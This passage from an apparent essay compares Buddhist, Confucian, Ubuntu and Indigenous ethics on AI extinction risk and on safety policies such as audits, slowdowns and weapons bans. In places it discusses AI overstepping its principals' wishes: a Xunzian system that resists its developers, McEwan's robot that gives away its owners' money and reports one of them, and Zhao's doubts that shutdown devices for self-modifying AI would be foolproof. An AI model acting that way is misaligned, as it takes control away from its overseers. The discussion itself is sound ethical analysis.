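Buddhists probably approve of a negotiated slowdown too, though for different reasons. At the symposium Scammell describes, "relaxing the speed of development" came up as one way to bring a less grasping spirit into AI. In the earlier example of a slowdown that also delays cures, a traditional Buddhist would compare human lives cut short by disease with the loss of all human births on Earth for an immense period, and would probably accept the slowdown. A secular Buddhist who cares only about people now alive would make the same calculation as the equivalence theorist, and might reject it. Neither would need the limit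 to be permanent, because Buddhists believe in gods and bodhisattvas who far surpass humanity and so have no objection in principle to a superior mind.

Outside audits have a precedent in Buddhist monasteries, where monks invite one another at the end of each rainy season to point out any fault they have seen, heard of or suspected. The custom is based on the idea that people are bad judges of their own conduct, which is also the main argument for auditing AI companies. Buddhist ethics supports liability less directly, because karma depends on intention and a company may cause harm it never intended. A Buddhist could still support making the company pay, to help the victims and encourage more care, but not out of a wish to see anyone punished.

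The *Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta* supports arguments both for and against a single secured project. Its ideal is one ruler over the whole earth, so Buddhists needn't object to concentrated power as such. But that ruler conquers without violence, and rival kings welcome him, so Buddhists should object to a project that held its lead by sabotage or threats of war. Even a peaceful project would depend on the character of whoever ran it, since in the discourse one king's neglect of the poor is enough to start society's decline.

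## Confucian ethics: descendants, roles and rites

When Buddhism spread through China, Confucians complained that its monks left their parents and died childless. They thought this was one of the worst ways to treat a parent. The same belief gives Confucians an argument against human extinction that does not depend on belief in a creator or rebirth.

Confucius taught in what is now eastern China around 500 BCE, and later followers collected his sayings in the *Analects*. Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, and Xunzi, in the third, developed his teaching in different directions. Confucianism shaped families, schools and governments in China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam, but it has no central authority to rule on doctrine.

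The political theorist Daniel Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, describes a Chinese political system that is officially Marxist but increasingly looks to Confucianism for legitimacy. The Chinese government also has other reasons for what it does, so its position on a treaty is poor evidence of what Confucian ethics implies about that treaty. The verdicts here rest on the classical texts and on philosophers who work with them.

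### Humaneness, ritual, roles and graded concern

The highest Confucian virtue is *ren*, usually translated as humaneness. When a student asked what it was, Confucius answered that it is to love others (*Analects* 12.22).

People become humane largely through *li*, or ritual, which includes sacrifices and funerals but also greetings, gifts and table manners. Confucius said that to be humane is to restrain oneself and return to ritual (12.1). Rituals can change, and he accepted silk caps in place of the traditional linen because they were more economical. But he kept bowing at the foot of the steps because he found the newer practice of bowing at the top arrogant (9.3).

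Everyone also has duties that come with their roles. When a duke asked about government, Confucius told him to let the ruler be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son (Analects 12.11). A father who neglects his children fails in his role, even if they are obedient.

Finally, Confucian ethics calls for more concern for some beings than for others. Mencius said that a good person is affectionate to family, humane to people in general and sparing with things, which include animals (*Mencius* 7A45). When Confucius's stables burned down, he asked whether anyone was hurt and did not ask about the horses (*Analects* 10.17). But Mencius also urged a king to care first for the elders of his own family and then extend the same care to the elders of other families (1A7).

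### What extinction would end

In *Mencius* 4A26, Mencius says there are three ways of failing one's parents and that having no heir is the worst. Heirs mattered because they made the offerings to the dead. A couple who died without heirs left their parents and earlier ancestors with nobody to remember them.

Extinction would do this to every family at once. It would also end every rite, along with the relationships in which people learn to be humane. This is a further-loss view, but a Confucian can say that extinction wrongs people who did exist and who relied on their descendants. That offers a reply to critics of the utilitarian version, who ask how anyone can wrong a person who never exists. The idea that people rely on their descendants has parallels in African thought about ancestors and the unborn.

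Confucians would therefore object strongly to the machine that persuades everyone by honest argument to stop having children, because it would have talked every son and daughter into failing to continue the family line. If a machine killed everyone instead, its victims would have failed nobody, and Confucians would blame the people who built it for cutting off other families' lines.

Mencius's sentence on childlessness may be weak support for an argument against extinction. He is mainly defending Shun, a legendary sage king who married without telling his parents because they would have forbidden it. In 4B30 he lists five kinds of bad conduct towards parents, including gambling and brawling, but not childlessness. An heir also traditionally meant a son, and families used the passage to justify taking concubines. Confucians who now count daughters are revising the tradition, as Confucius did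 when he accepted a change in ceremonial caps. This revision doesn't affect the argument against extinction, which requires only descendants of some kind.

### From each family to humanity

A harder problem is that a duty to one's own parents doesn't extend to other people's parents. A couple with three healthy children have fulfilled the duty in *Mencius* 4A26, even if they stand by while the family next door dies out. Billions of separate family duties therefore don't obviously add up to a single duty held by humanity as a whole.

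No family can continue alone. Confucian ritual forbade marriage between people with the same surname, so every family line depended on others for spouses. Childless couples often adopted a nephew, which is possible only if a relative can spare a son. Each family therefore has a stake in the survival of many others, though perhaps not of all humanity.

The *Analects* offers a better answer in 20.1, which praises the early kings for reviving fallen states and restoring broken family lines. On this model, rulers are responsible for family lines other than their own. Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century philosopher, called Heaven his father, Earth his mother and all people his brothers and sisters. If humanity is a single family, it can collectively fail its parents. This is the most direct argument for a duty held by humanity as a whole, but it depends on accepting Zhang's cosmology. The argument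 from rulers' duties assumes less and also identifies who should act. People who govern are responsible for preventing extinction, and the farmer in Peru has done most of her share if she raises her children well.

### Does graded concern fade to nothing?

If people owe more to their own families than to strangers, they might owe almost nothing to people born in a thousand years. In a crude model where each generation counts half as much as the one before it, people ten generations away would count for less than a thousandth as much as people alive now. If the population stayed constant, all future generations together, including Sagan's 500 trillion people, would count for no more than the present one (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1).

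Mencius never assigned numbers to concern, and the model leaves out how the duty works. Each generation owes the next a full upbringing, including the ability to raise children in turn. The duty passes from generation to generation without weakening, even if nobody feels much for their distant descendants. Confucius thought the pattern of the rites would be recognisable after a hundred generations (*Analects* 2.23), a much longer horizon than the seven generations of some Indigenous teachings.

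Graded concern gives a weak reason to stop someone from burying a poison that will leak in a thousand years, because the poison will harm nobody whom they or their grandchildren will ever meet. It gives a stronger reason to prevent AI from killing everyone this century, because the victims would include people's own children.

Graded concern makes the slowdown that delays cures harder to justify. If a woman's father has a disease that faster AI might cure, her strong duty to him seems to require her to oppose the treaty. If she is the minister negotiating it, though, her office changes what she should do. Mencius admired Yu, who spent years draining the great flood and passed his own door three times without going in. Yu felt that if anyone drowned, he had drowned them himself (4B29). Asked what Shun would have done if his father had killed a man, Mencius said that Shun would have given up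 the throne and fled with him (7A35). A minister who can't put the public first should likewise resign rather than alter the treaty for her father's sake.

### The child at the well

In his best-known argument, Mencius imagines a person who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well (2A6). Anyone would feel alarm and pity, he says, and not because they want the parents' gratitude or a good reputation. He calls this feeling the sprout of humaneness. People also have sprouts of righteousness, propriety and wisdom, and they can cultivate all four or let them wither.

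One Confucian account bases dignity on these sprouts, holding that everyone has worth because everyone has the capacity for moral growth, even those who have not yet developed it. On another account, people earn their dignity by how they live. *Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) holds that the effort to become good defines a person, and that merely eating and sleeping doesn't make anyone a true person.

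The two accounts disagree about the people who most need protection. A newborn has the capacity for moral effort but hasn't made any, so only the first account protects her directly. A patient who will never regain consciousness may have neither the capacity nor the effort. Confucians would still protect him as somebody's father, but that protection is less secure than under the Catholic view, which holds that his worth doesn't depend on anyone else. Earned dignity is a poor basis for limits on what states or machines may do to people, because it doesn't directly protect those who have made no moral effort.

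Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher in Hong Kong, applies the idea of earned dignity to robots in an interview that Zhu and colleagues quote. If personhood is something that "You need to achieve", robots might achieve it too, by taking on the ethical roles and duties that humans have.

### Rites for robots

Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Alan Strudler want people to give robots rites rather than rights. They use an analogy from basketball. If the point guard fails to pass to a team-mate who is wide open under the basket, the team-mate doesn't complain that the guard violated her right to the ball, but any player on the team can say that the guard played badly. Kim and Strudler think people and robots should work together in the same way, with duties that come from their roles in a shared task.

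An engineer who kicks a humanoid robot to test its balance serves his team's purpose, but one who kicks it for fun damages his own character and fails in his role. His colleagues can tell him so without deciding whether the robot has rights or feelings. Kim and Strudler add that people who abuse machines made in the human image degrade themselves. That worry has an old precedent in *Mencius* 1A4, where Confucius curses whoever first made human figures to bury with the dead, wishing that he have no descendants.

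The proposal works less well if a robot can suffer. If a team's purpose requires tormenting someone, role duties might allow it, whereas a right would protect the victim. Kim and Strudler accept that their model suits groups like families and teams, and that strangers need rights to fall back on. A machine that a company can copy, sell and delete is in some ways more like a stranger than a team-mate.

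Confucians who write about robots are mostly interested in how the machines affect people. Zhu and colleagues argue that a social robot should be something like a good friend, which for Confucius means a companion who makes one a better person. It might refuse an immoral request and even rebuke the person who asked. How it should do so depends on its relationship with that person, just as a father's refusal to answer a rude child affects her differently from a stranger's.

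Wong, in *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, emphasises what ritual communicates and how it forms people. He applies this to what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. People learn to care by caring, so if robots nurse elderly parents, their children may never learn how. Vallor would limit the robots to the most exhausting tasks so that people keep practising. Wong agrees but thinks the loss is also collective, because rituals of care give the work its meaning, and a society that drops them may stop seeing the point of care. Bell suggests making robot carers ugly so that nobody gets too attached to them.

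Confucian sources give reasons both for and against thinking that an artificial mind could carry on the human line. In *Intelligence and Wisdom* (edited by Song, 2021), the philosopher Chenyang Li argues that Mencius drew the line between beings that have a humane heart and beings that don't, which would put a machine with such a heart on the human side. But according to the *Zuozhuan*, an ancient chronicle, spirits do not accept offerings from those who are not their kin, and for that reason families usually adopted heirs from within the lineage. Most traditional Confucians would therefore see a world of machines as one in which every family had died out, even if the machines were courteous.

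### Zhao Tingyang on building superintelligence

Song reports that Chinese thinkers have panicked much less than Western ones about existential risk from AI. She attributes this partly to Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, none of which, she says, treats humanity as supreme. That seems too simple, since Xunzi called human beings the most precious things under Heaven. One of her contributors is also thoroughly alarmed about this risk.

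Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, bases his argument on the *Book of Changes*, one of the Confucian classics, though he also borrows from Daoists and Buddhists. He takes the book's central idea to be *shengsheng*, the continuing flourishing of life. Ancient people invented ploughs, boats and writing to secure a future, and he thinks all invention has this purpose, so he concludes that no invention may threaten the existence it was meant to serve. Because nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, building one means risking everything, which he considers irrational however large the possible benefit. He objects even to a benevolent superintelligence, because people would survive but live under a ruler they had made for themselves.

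He concludes that people should prohibit AI that is both all-powerful and capable of reflecting on itself. He considers a built-in program that would destroy any AI that tampered with its own code, but he doubts that any such device would be foolproof. He also doubts that states will restrain themselves individually, because each can act rationally and still contribute to a result that is ruinous for all of them. He wants a world political order, which he calls *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), with the power to limit dangerous technology everywhere.

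The weakest part of Zhao's account is his claim that AI becomes a mortal threat only when it becomes self-aware, and that people can control any machine that isn't. A system could pursue a harmful goal very competently without being self-aware, so regulators who waited for signs of self-awareness might wait too long. Zhao also wrote in 2021 that a machine asked for the last digit of pi would go on calculating forever, but today's chatbots answer that there isn't one. The argument from *shengsheng* doesn't depend on his claim about self-awareness, because it applies to any technology that could end the species. But almost any powerful technology has some tiny probability of doing that, so Zhao needs a threshold, which he doesn't give.

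Li reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in the same book. He thinks humanity never had the fixed essence it claimed, so merging with machines would be a change to celebrate. He would build advanced AI and require it to benefit people above all. Neither philosopher speaks for the tradition, but Zhao's position fits better with the duty to have descendants. Zhao has not become more confident since. In his recommendation of a new book on superintelligence, which Fudan University (2026) published, he warns that every response proposed so far has shortcomings and may fail.

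### One project under the able and virtuous

Confucians have an unusually good argument for a single secured AI project. They believe the most able and virtuous should govern, and they have generally preferred one centre of authority to many competing ones. When a king asked how the world could be settled, Mencius replied that it would be settled by unity, and that someone who took no pleasure in killing would unite it (1A6). A race among rival companies closely resembles the warring states of Mencius's time. Someone who accepts this might want the best people in one careful state to build the most capable AI first.

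Mencius, however, distinguished a true king, who wins people over by his virtue and can start from a tiny territory, from a hegemon, who uses force under a show of humaneness and needs a large state to do it (2A3). The single project keeps others from building AI of their own, and if it does so by threats or sabotage, it is a hegemon's project by this definition.

Even if the project used no force, someone would still have to establish that its leaders were virtuous. Mencius told a king not to promote a man because the king's courtiers praised him, or even because all the officials did. When the whole people called the man worthy, the king should look into it and appoint him only after seeing for himself (1B7). A secured project almost has to be secret, so the people who would have to judge its leaders could not watch them at work.

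The leaders might also change, and a good first director couldn't guarantee a good successor. Mencius held that a ruler who mutilates humaneness and righteousness is no longer a ruler, and that the people who killed the last Shang king had merely punished a criminal (1B8). Removing a bad ruler is the tradition's final safeguard when a ruler's virtue fails. A project that controlled a superintelligence no rival could match would take that safeguard away.

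The best reply comes from Confucius, who thought poorly of Guan Zhong's manners but praised him for helping a hegemon bring the states together without war. He said that people still enjoyed the benefits, and that they would be living like barbarians if Guan Zhong had failed (*Analects* 14.16–17). So a Confucian could accept a hegemon's project if the alternative were ruin. Mencius disagreed, and found it insulting to be compared with Guan Zhong (2A1).

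On balance, the demand for virtue counts decisively against the project. Confucian ethics still supports a single authority that limits dangerous AI without racing to build it, which is close to what Zhao proposes. Under his test of "Confucian improvement", a change is good only if everyone gains from it, whereas economists usually require only that nobody loses. A project that left other countries permanently behind would fail this test. Critics such as William Callahan suspect that *tianxia* would itself become a hegemony with China at its centre, and Mencius's distinction between kings and hegemons gives Confucians a reason to take that suspicion seriously.

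### The other five measures

A passage in Mencius can be used to support the ban on lethal decisions by machines. He told a king who blamed famine deaths on the harvest that this was like stabbing a man and blaming the weapon (1A3). By the same reasoning, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can't shift the blame to it. A machine also lacks the pity that people feel when they see a child about to fall into a well. Liu (2023) accepts in *Confucian robotic ethics* that robots cannot have our innate moral sentiments. According to Ding in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, Zhao lists AI weapons among his near-term worries. The tradition does allow wars to rescue people from tyrants, and followers of Xunzi, who trusted rules more than feelings, might prefer a machine that obeys the laws of war to a frightened soldier who doesn't. Confucians would probably approve of the ban, though followers of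 Mencius would approve more firmly.

Confucians would also approve of outside audits with liability, despite an old suspicion of law. Confucius warned that people governed by punishments learn to evade them and feel no shame (*Analects* 2.3), and some companies treat compliance this way. Xunzi likewise held that good order comes from good people and that no set of laws can produce it. In the seventeenth century, Huang Zongxi replied that good laws have to come first, because bad laws constrain good people. In practice, imperial China combined the two approaches, training officials in the classics and sending censors to inspect them. The censors were expected to criticise even the emperor.

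A negotiated slowdown also has Confucian support. When a student became governor of a town, Confucius advised him not to hurry, because haste would keep him from reaching his goal (13.17). Zhao would consider a treaty second best to a permanent ban under a world authority. Li would want the slowdown to last only until the machines had been made ethical.

Confucians approve of alignment research conditionally, and they disagree about what it should aim at. Li finds in the tradition a Mencian model, in which developers give a system something like a caring heart, and a Xunzian model, in which they give it good rules. Zhu and colleagues set out three rules that Liu has proposed. A robot must first fulfil its assigned role; it should avoid doing what people would most hate, when it has other options; and it must help people to improve morally and refuse to help them do evil. The order is worrying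 because, if the role always comes first, a robot built as a torturer should torture. The rules also need to require that the role be legitimate.

The classics are more helpful on obedience. Confucius said that a minister should not deceive his ruler but should oppose him openly (Analects 14.22). An AI system that objected honestly and never schemed would do much of what alignment researchers want. They would be less happy with Xunzi's view that one should follow the Way rather than the ruler when the two conflict, since a system that trusted its own idea of the Way could justify resisting its developers. Liu is also wary of any rule that lets a robot harm individuals to protect humanity, because people have used the idea of humanity to justify eugenics and ethnic cleansing. Zhao rejects the whole approach of giving machines values, because he expects a self-aware machine to delete any that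 get in its way. He thinks a machine with no desires at all would be safer.

Confucian ethics gives limited support to AI welfare protections. In Mencius 1A7, a king sees a terrified ox on its way to sacrifice, cannot bear the sight and orders a sheep used instead. Mencius tells him that this is how humaneness works, since he had seen the ox and not the sheep. The story supports small courtesies to machines that people deal with directly, such as letting a chatbot end an abusive conversation. It gives much less support to protecting a million copies being tested in a data centre, where nobody sees them. Confucians could extend their concern to the copies, as Mencius hoped the king would extend his to his people, but they would put human beings first and would mostly resist calling the protections rights.

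## Ubuntu ethics: personhood through relationships

Confucians think people become good by filling their roles well. Many people in sub-Saharan Africa use a similar idea to explain what makes someone a person. The Zulu saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu* means that a person is a person through other persons. *Ubuntu*, roughly "humanness", is the quality of someone who lives by it.

The saying makes a factual claim that nobody learns to speak, reason or keep a promise alone, and a moral claim that people ought to live in harmony with others and care for them. The moral claim doesn't follow directly from the factual one, since a swindler also learned to speak from other people. Philosophers of ubuntu have tried to connect the two claims, mostly in the last sixty years, drawing on a largely oral tradition. "African" is a loose label for their work, since not all Africans share these beliefs and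 some people elsewhere do.

### Two accounts of personhood

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti took the saying literally. He thought human beings become persons gradually after birth, as a community takes them in and they take on its duties. *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, 2022) quotes his remark that "the older an individual gets, the more of a person he becomes". Everyday speech gives him some support. Yoruba speakers say that someone who behaves badly is not a person, and Akan speakers in Ghana say that an exemplary human being is truly a person.

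Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, objected that such views give the community too much power. If a community can make someone a person, it can presumably also refuse to, and a dissident or a severely disabled child might then have no rights against it. Gyekye cited an Akan proverb that someone who descends from heaven descends into a human society. The proverb implies that people need society, but also that they enter it with a capacity for moral judgment that society didn't create. He defended a moderate version, in which people have heavy duties to the community but keep certain individual rights. He accepted "not a person" as a criticism of someone's conduct, but insisted that others still owe that human being decent treatment. Menkiti's account needs some limit of this kind, because otherwise a government that used AI to score its citizens' contributions could cite the tradition to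 justify mistreating low scorers.

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, has turned ubuntu into a principle of right action. *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations* (Nyamudo, 2026) quotes his account of the principle's two parts, identity and solidarity. Identity means sharing a way of life, so that people think of themselves as "we" and take part in joint projects. Solidarity means caring about other people's quality of life for their own sake. A good family has both. Colleagues who cooperate well but don't care about one another have only identity, and an anonymous donor to a foreign hospital has only solidarity.

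For Metz, an act is right if it respects people as beings capable of such relationships. Dignity therefore depends on this capacity and not, as in Menkiti's account, on achievement, so a hermit has as much dignity as a village elder. This largely answers Gyekye's objection, because a community can't remove a capacity by disapproving of someone.

Metz avoids relying on ancestors or spirits because he thinks claims about what exists can't establish what people ought to do. In *How not to ground an African moral theory*, Flikschuh (2025) replies that Metz breaks his own rule when he derives moral status from a property that persons have. She asks whether he is rejecting all metaphysics or only African metaphysics. Their dispute matters for the question of human extinction because the ancestors are central to the traditional argument against it.

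### The dead, the living and the unborn

In many African accounts, a community includes the living, the dead whom people remember, and those not yet born. Menkiti held that duties to ancestors last only as long as their ties to the community do. Human extinction would end all these ties at once, because nobody would be left to remember the dead.

That would be a loss in addition to the deaths of the living, but a limited one. Most ancestors are forgotten after a few generations anyway, so extinction would take from each only the years of remembrance they had left. To show that the end of the community is itself a great loss, the argument has to include the unborn.

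Kevin Behrens argues that the land belongs to all generations. As Nyamudo reports his argument, people owe earlier generations gratitude for the land and should show it by handing on an environment that can meet basic needs. Because this debt is to ancestors, Behrens doesn't have to explain how anyone can owe something to people who may never exist.

His argument works better as a guide to what heirs should receive than as a reason to have heirs. Nyamudo discusses a case from the philosopher Clark Wolf that has the same limitation. Thomas lives alone on an island with a renewable resource. He knows that another man will arrive when he dies, and so on without end. If Thomas uses up the resource, he lives better but the men who come after him cannot survive, so he clearly wrongs them. But these men arrive whatever Thomas does, while nobody would arrive after human extinction. If a machine persuaded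 everyone by honest argument to stop having children, the last generation could leave clean rivers and healthy forests, and nobody would be deprived. Behrens could reply that the ancestors preserved the land for their descendants, so leaving it empty defeats the purpose of their gift.

Nyamudo goes further and argues that the unborn have the same dignity as the living, because they belong to the community and influence what it does. For example, a village may plant slow-growing trees for their benefit. Taken literally, this implies that a couple who stop at two children exclude a third from the community. The view is more plausible if the unborn are members as a group, whoever they turn out to be. A couple could then have few children or none, but it would be wrong for a whole generation to leave no successors.

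Whether extinction is a loss beyond the deaths it involves therefore depends on the version of ubuntu. On Metz's principle, extinction seems to be mainly a terrible breach of existing relationships, since people who never exist have no capacity to relate to anyone, which is close to an equivalence view. On the traditional picture, the community itself matters in addition to its members, so its end is a further loss even if everyone dies peacefully.

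### Whether extinction should come first

In *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker et al., 2024), five bioethicists, including the Ghanaian philosopher Caesar Atuire, question how much attention the danger of extinction deserves. They begin with a Buddhist tale about a hare that is hit by a falling fruit, decides the earth is ending and starts a stampede. They want people to take extinction risk seriously alongside other problems.

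They first consider who is giving the warnings. Many come from technology executives, whose companies profit from AI, and from effective altruists, who are mostly young, white and Western. They cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which African and South American countries were not represented. They also object to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because it is presented as representing all humanity but relies on utilitarian premises. Ubuntu, by contrast, may permit some partiality towards people alive now. They argue that if AI killed everyone, the people who never came to exist as a result would not have been wronged.

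They also argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant microbes, which they assume are at least as likely to threaten humanity's existence. A halt could delay new medicines. AI already harms people through biased policing, hiring and medical advice. They suggest that building solidarity among people alive today might prepare the world for every existential threat and make people care more about later generations.

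The best reply accepts most of these moral premises. Someone can give priority to their own family and to people now alive and still rank AI risk among their highest priorities, because a catastrophe this century would kill their family and everyone else's. The argument about people who never exist counts only against those who base their concern on future lives. Uncertainty about the odds doesn't justify ignoring the risk either. *Big bang, low bar* argues, in response to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, that the worse a possible failure is, the more unlikely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Jecker and colleagues offer no estimate showing that an AI catastrophe is that unlikely.

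*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, and reading about catastrophe didn't reduce that worry. This is good evidence about the public but little evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money and might still neglect one problem for another.

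This reply does not answer the complaint about who gets heard. Even if the danger is as great as the labs say, the people who would bear the burden of a safety measure have had little part in designing it.

### What relational ethics asks of AI

Metz discusses the design of AI systems in a chapter of *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (edited by Okyere-Manu, 2021). Programmers often like utilitarianism because they can express it in numbers. Metz argues that a machine programmed to maximise wellbeing would go wrong in four ways.

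The first concerns dignity. Suppose a self-driving car carries two critically injured passengers and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. A utilitarian car would presumably kill one person to save two. Metz thinks this would be wrong because of the pedestrian's dignity, whether dignity comes from community or from vital force, an energy from God that many Africans believe is present in everything and strongest in people.

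The second concerns the rights of groups. If foreign powers enslaved a small African people to mine minerals, and enough people elsewhere benefited, a utilitarian weapon would fight for the slavers. Metz thinks the weapon should help the enslaved, however many others benefit.

He also defends partiality to family. A household robot should save its owner's mother before a visitor, even if the visitor is younger and healthier. Finally, he argues that people should be free to sacrifice themselves even when strict utilitarianism forbids it. A hungry mother may give her food to her son even if she would benefit from it slightly more, and a parent should be able to tell a robot to rescue a child first in a fire.

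The objection about dignity also applies to a superintelligence replacing humanity with happier beings. The argument for partiality is harder to extend, because a robot in one house can put that family first, but a system with a billion users can't put every family first. If it favoured its developers' relatives, it would be like an official who spends public money on his own family, which Metz considers plainly unjust. A personal assistant can reasonably be partial, but a superintelligence would probably be more like a system that allocates hospital beds, which should not be.

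Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* focuses more on the conception of personhood underlying AI. He argues that AI developers have relied on the traditional Western view that rationality makes someone a person. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei add that people long used such standards to exclude women, non-white people and people with cognitive impairments. Mhlambi replaces rationality with relationality, so that someone is a person through how they strengthen relationships between people, in Wright's summary (2020). He also includes relationships with ancestors, nature and the cosmos. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020), he concludes that the harms caused by automated decisions are fundamentally violations of relational personhood.

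Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a woman a loan because many of her neighbours have defaulted. A critic concerned only with individual rights would ask whether the system judged her accurately. A critic who follows Mhlambi's approach would also ask what happens to the neighbourhood when the system turns down everyone who lives there. This is an improvement, because decisions that are each accurate can still ruin a community. Mhlambi's historical point is weaker, since the misuse of an idea doesn't show that it is false. Communities have also excluded people for failing to fit in, so the individual rights Gyekye defends are still needed.

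### Klara, Adam and the robot colleague

If relationships make someone a person, a robot with the right relationships might be a person too. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei test this idea on two robots from novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is a loyal companion to a sick girl, and the family grows close to her. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is brilliant and apparently sentient, but he gives his owners' money to charity and reports one of them for lying in court. The other owner smashes his head with a hammer.

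Jecker, Atuire and Ajei conclude that Klara is a person and Adam is not. To count as a person, they argue, a robot must be able to commune with human beings and show social virtues such as kindness and loyalty, but it need not be sentient. They point out that American soldiers in Iraq gave medals and funerals to bomb-disposal robots. However, the soldiers' attachment does not show that people owe robots anything. A company could also design a robot to be lovable in order to sell it, and would then be creating its moral standing too.

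*Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work* objects that robots can't share in solidarity because they have no interests. A robot can cover for a sick colleague, but the colleague can't return the favour, because a robot is never sick or tired. Metz's principle supports this objection, since nobody can care about a robot's quality of life if it has none.

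Jecker, Atuire and Ajei reply that African traditions recognise duties to ancestors, who are not sentient either. The comparison is weak because an ancestor was once a living person, and many people who honour their ancestors believe these ancestors still take an interest in the family.

Metz's principle would work better for Adam. He distinguishes between beings that can give friendship and beings that can only receive it, so a machine that could suffer might have some standing even if it never made a friend. This seems right, because suffering matters even when the victim has no friends. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei partly allow for such cases. They draw on the belief of the Bulsa people of northern Ghana that any being in a relationship with humans deserves some respect, and they condemn the attack on Adam. They also insist that humans keep the final authority to deactivate a dangerous robot.

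They then imagine an improved Klara who relates to the girl better than any human could. They would still save a human before her, other things being equal, though they would save her before Hitler. This preference is hard to reconcile with their claim to reject any arbitrary hierarchy between humans and other beings. If being a person means relating well to humans, a universe containing only AI successors would contain no persons, however kind they were to one another. Traditions that treat machines as possible kin may judge such a universe differently.

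### Who would sit on the auditing body

The verdicts on the six measures are again inferences. Outside audits with liability fit ubuntu best, because they make developers answer to the people their systems affect.

Suppose a foreign company wants to release an AI system that will advise nurses in rural clinics in three African countries, and safety researchers worry that the underlying model could escape human control. Auditors applying ubuntu would first ask who is responsible. Metz treats machines as tools, so he would blame a dangerous car on whoever made it, or on whoever let it onto the road when they knew or should have known how it was made. By the same reasoning, the company would be liable for the AI system, and the auditors would share the blame if they approved it carelessly, since it is their job to know how it was made.

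The auditors would then need to check more than error rates. A system might diagnose malaria accurately but leave nurses with so little to do that patients no longer have anyone who knows them. On Metz's account, that would damage both identity and solidarity.

The choice of auditors matters most. In a commentary on their paper, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, want people who directly experience the harms of AI to have a stronger voice. A body of fifteen members could work as follows:

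- Five engineers and safety researchers, because nurses can't inspect a model's code.
- Six people elected by patients, nurses and the workers who label the training data.
- Two officials from the countries' health regulators.
- Two trustees for people not yet born, who would speak mainly about irreversible dangers.

The numbers are only an illustration. Elections would help answer Gyekye's worry, because without them a few senior men might claim to speak for everyone. The company would have to answer questions but would have no vote.

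Metz cites African practices of seeking consensus, in which everyone sits together until they reach a solution, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. When a decision requires consensus and people fail to agree, the default stands. At the Geneva weapons talks, the default is no new rules. An auditing body should instead make it no release, so that a system is released only if the members agree. One stubborn member could then delay a useful system, so she should have to publish her reasons. The others might also press her to give in, so the body should protect her right to dissent. In an emergency, a few members should be able to halt a system without waiting for the rest.

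If the system harmed patients, ubuntu would favour reconciliation over punishment. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which drew on ubuntu, offered amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes under apartheid. A company could similarly get a lighter penalty for revealing everything it knew about a failure, which would help others avoid the same mistake. But many South African victims waited years for payments much smaller than the commission had recommended. Compensation should therefore come first, and the company's honesty shouldn't reduce it.

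Neither liability nor reconciliation would help after human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or forgive. For the most dangerous models, the power to stop a release matters far more than any penalty. The three countries might struggle to use that power alone. Tech Policy Press's *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* warns that many governance models assume strong regulators and a domestic AI industry. A shared regional body would be more realistic and harder for a large company to ignore.

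### Treaties, weapons and the remaining measures

Ubuntu also conditionally supports a negotiated slowdown. In the earlier example of a slowdown that delays cures, Metz's principle gives no formula for weighing expected deaths from AI against deaths from disease, but solidarity with people already sick counts heavily against the delay. The traditional version would give more weight to extinction, because extinction would also end the community of the dead and the unborn. Under both versions, as for a Muslim jurist, the treaty should spare medical research and give other countries a say, since a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would be a poor example of consensus.

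The lethal-decision ban is more controversial in Ubuntu ethics than in the Catholic or Buddhist traditions. Metz approves of an automated weapon that helps an oppressed people resist its oppressors, and a ban might take that weapon away. But he is discussing which side should have the weapon, not whether a human must approve each strike, so an oppressed people could perhaps use smart weapons under human control. Ubuntu also offers a reason for the ban, since a machine can't make peace with the people it is fighting. Ubuntu ethicists would probably approve of the ban, provided it binds powerful states as firmly as weak ones.

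Ubuntu ethics supports alignment research if the research doesn't aim to maximise total wellbeing and the people who will live with AI systems help decide how those systems should behave.

Ubuntu ethics gives limited support to AI welfare protections. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei would protect a household robot that has become part of a family, but their argument gives little protection to the million copies in the earlier stress test, which have no such ties. Metz's principle would protect the copies if they could suffer. Neither approach would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system.

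Ubuntu ethics conflicts most with a single secured project. Like the Vatican, Jecker and colleagues worry about concentrated power. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African states adopted in 1981, gives peoples a right to resist domination. A country that had no say in the project and could not leave it would be its subject rather than its partner, even if supporters defended the project as the only way to save everyone's family.

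## Indigenous perspectives: kinship, past catastrophe and later generations

Ubuntu philosophers disagree about whether a robot could join a human community. Some Indigenous writers in North America and the Pacific already count animals, plants, rocks and winds as members of the community, so adding a machine would be less surprising.

The UN estimates that there are about 476 million Indigenous people, living in some 90 countries and belonging to several thousand groups. They share no scripture or founder. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) denies that there is a single Indigenous perspective. One Lakota person's idea about stones is not evidence of what a Sámi herder thinks, and other Lakota people may reject it.

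### Machines as relatives

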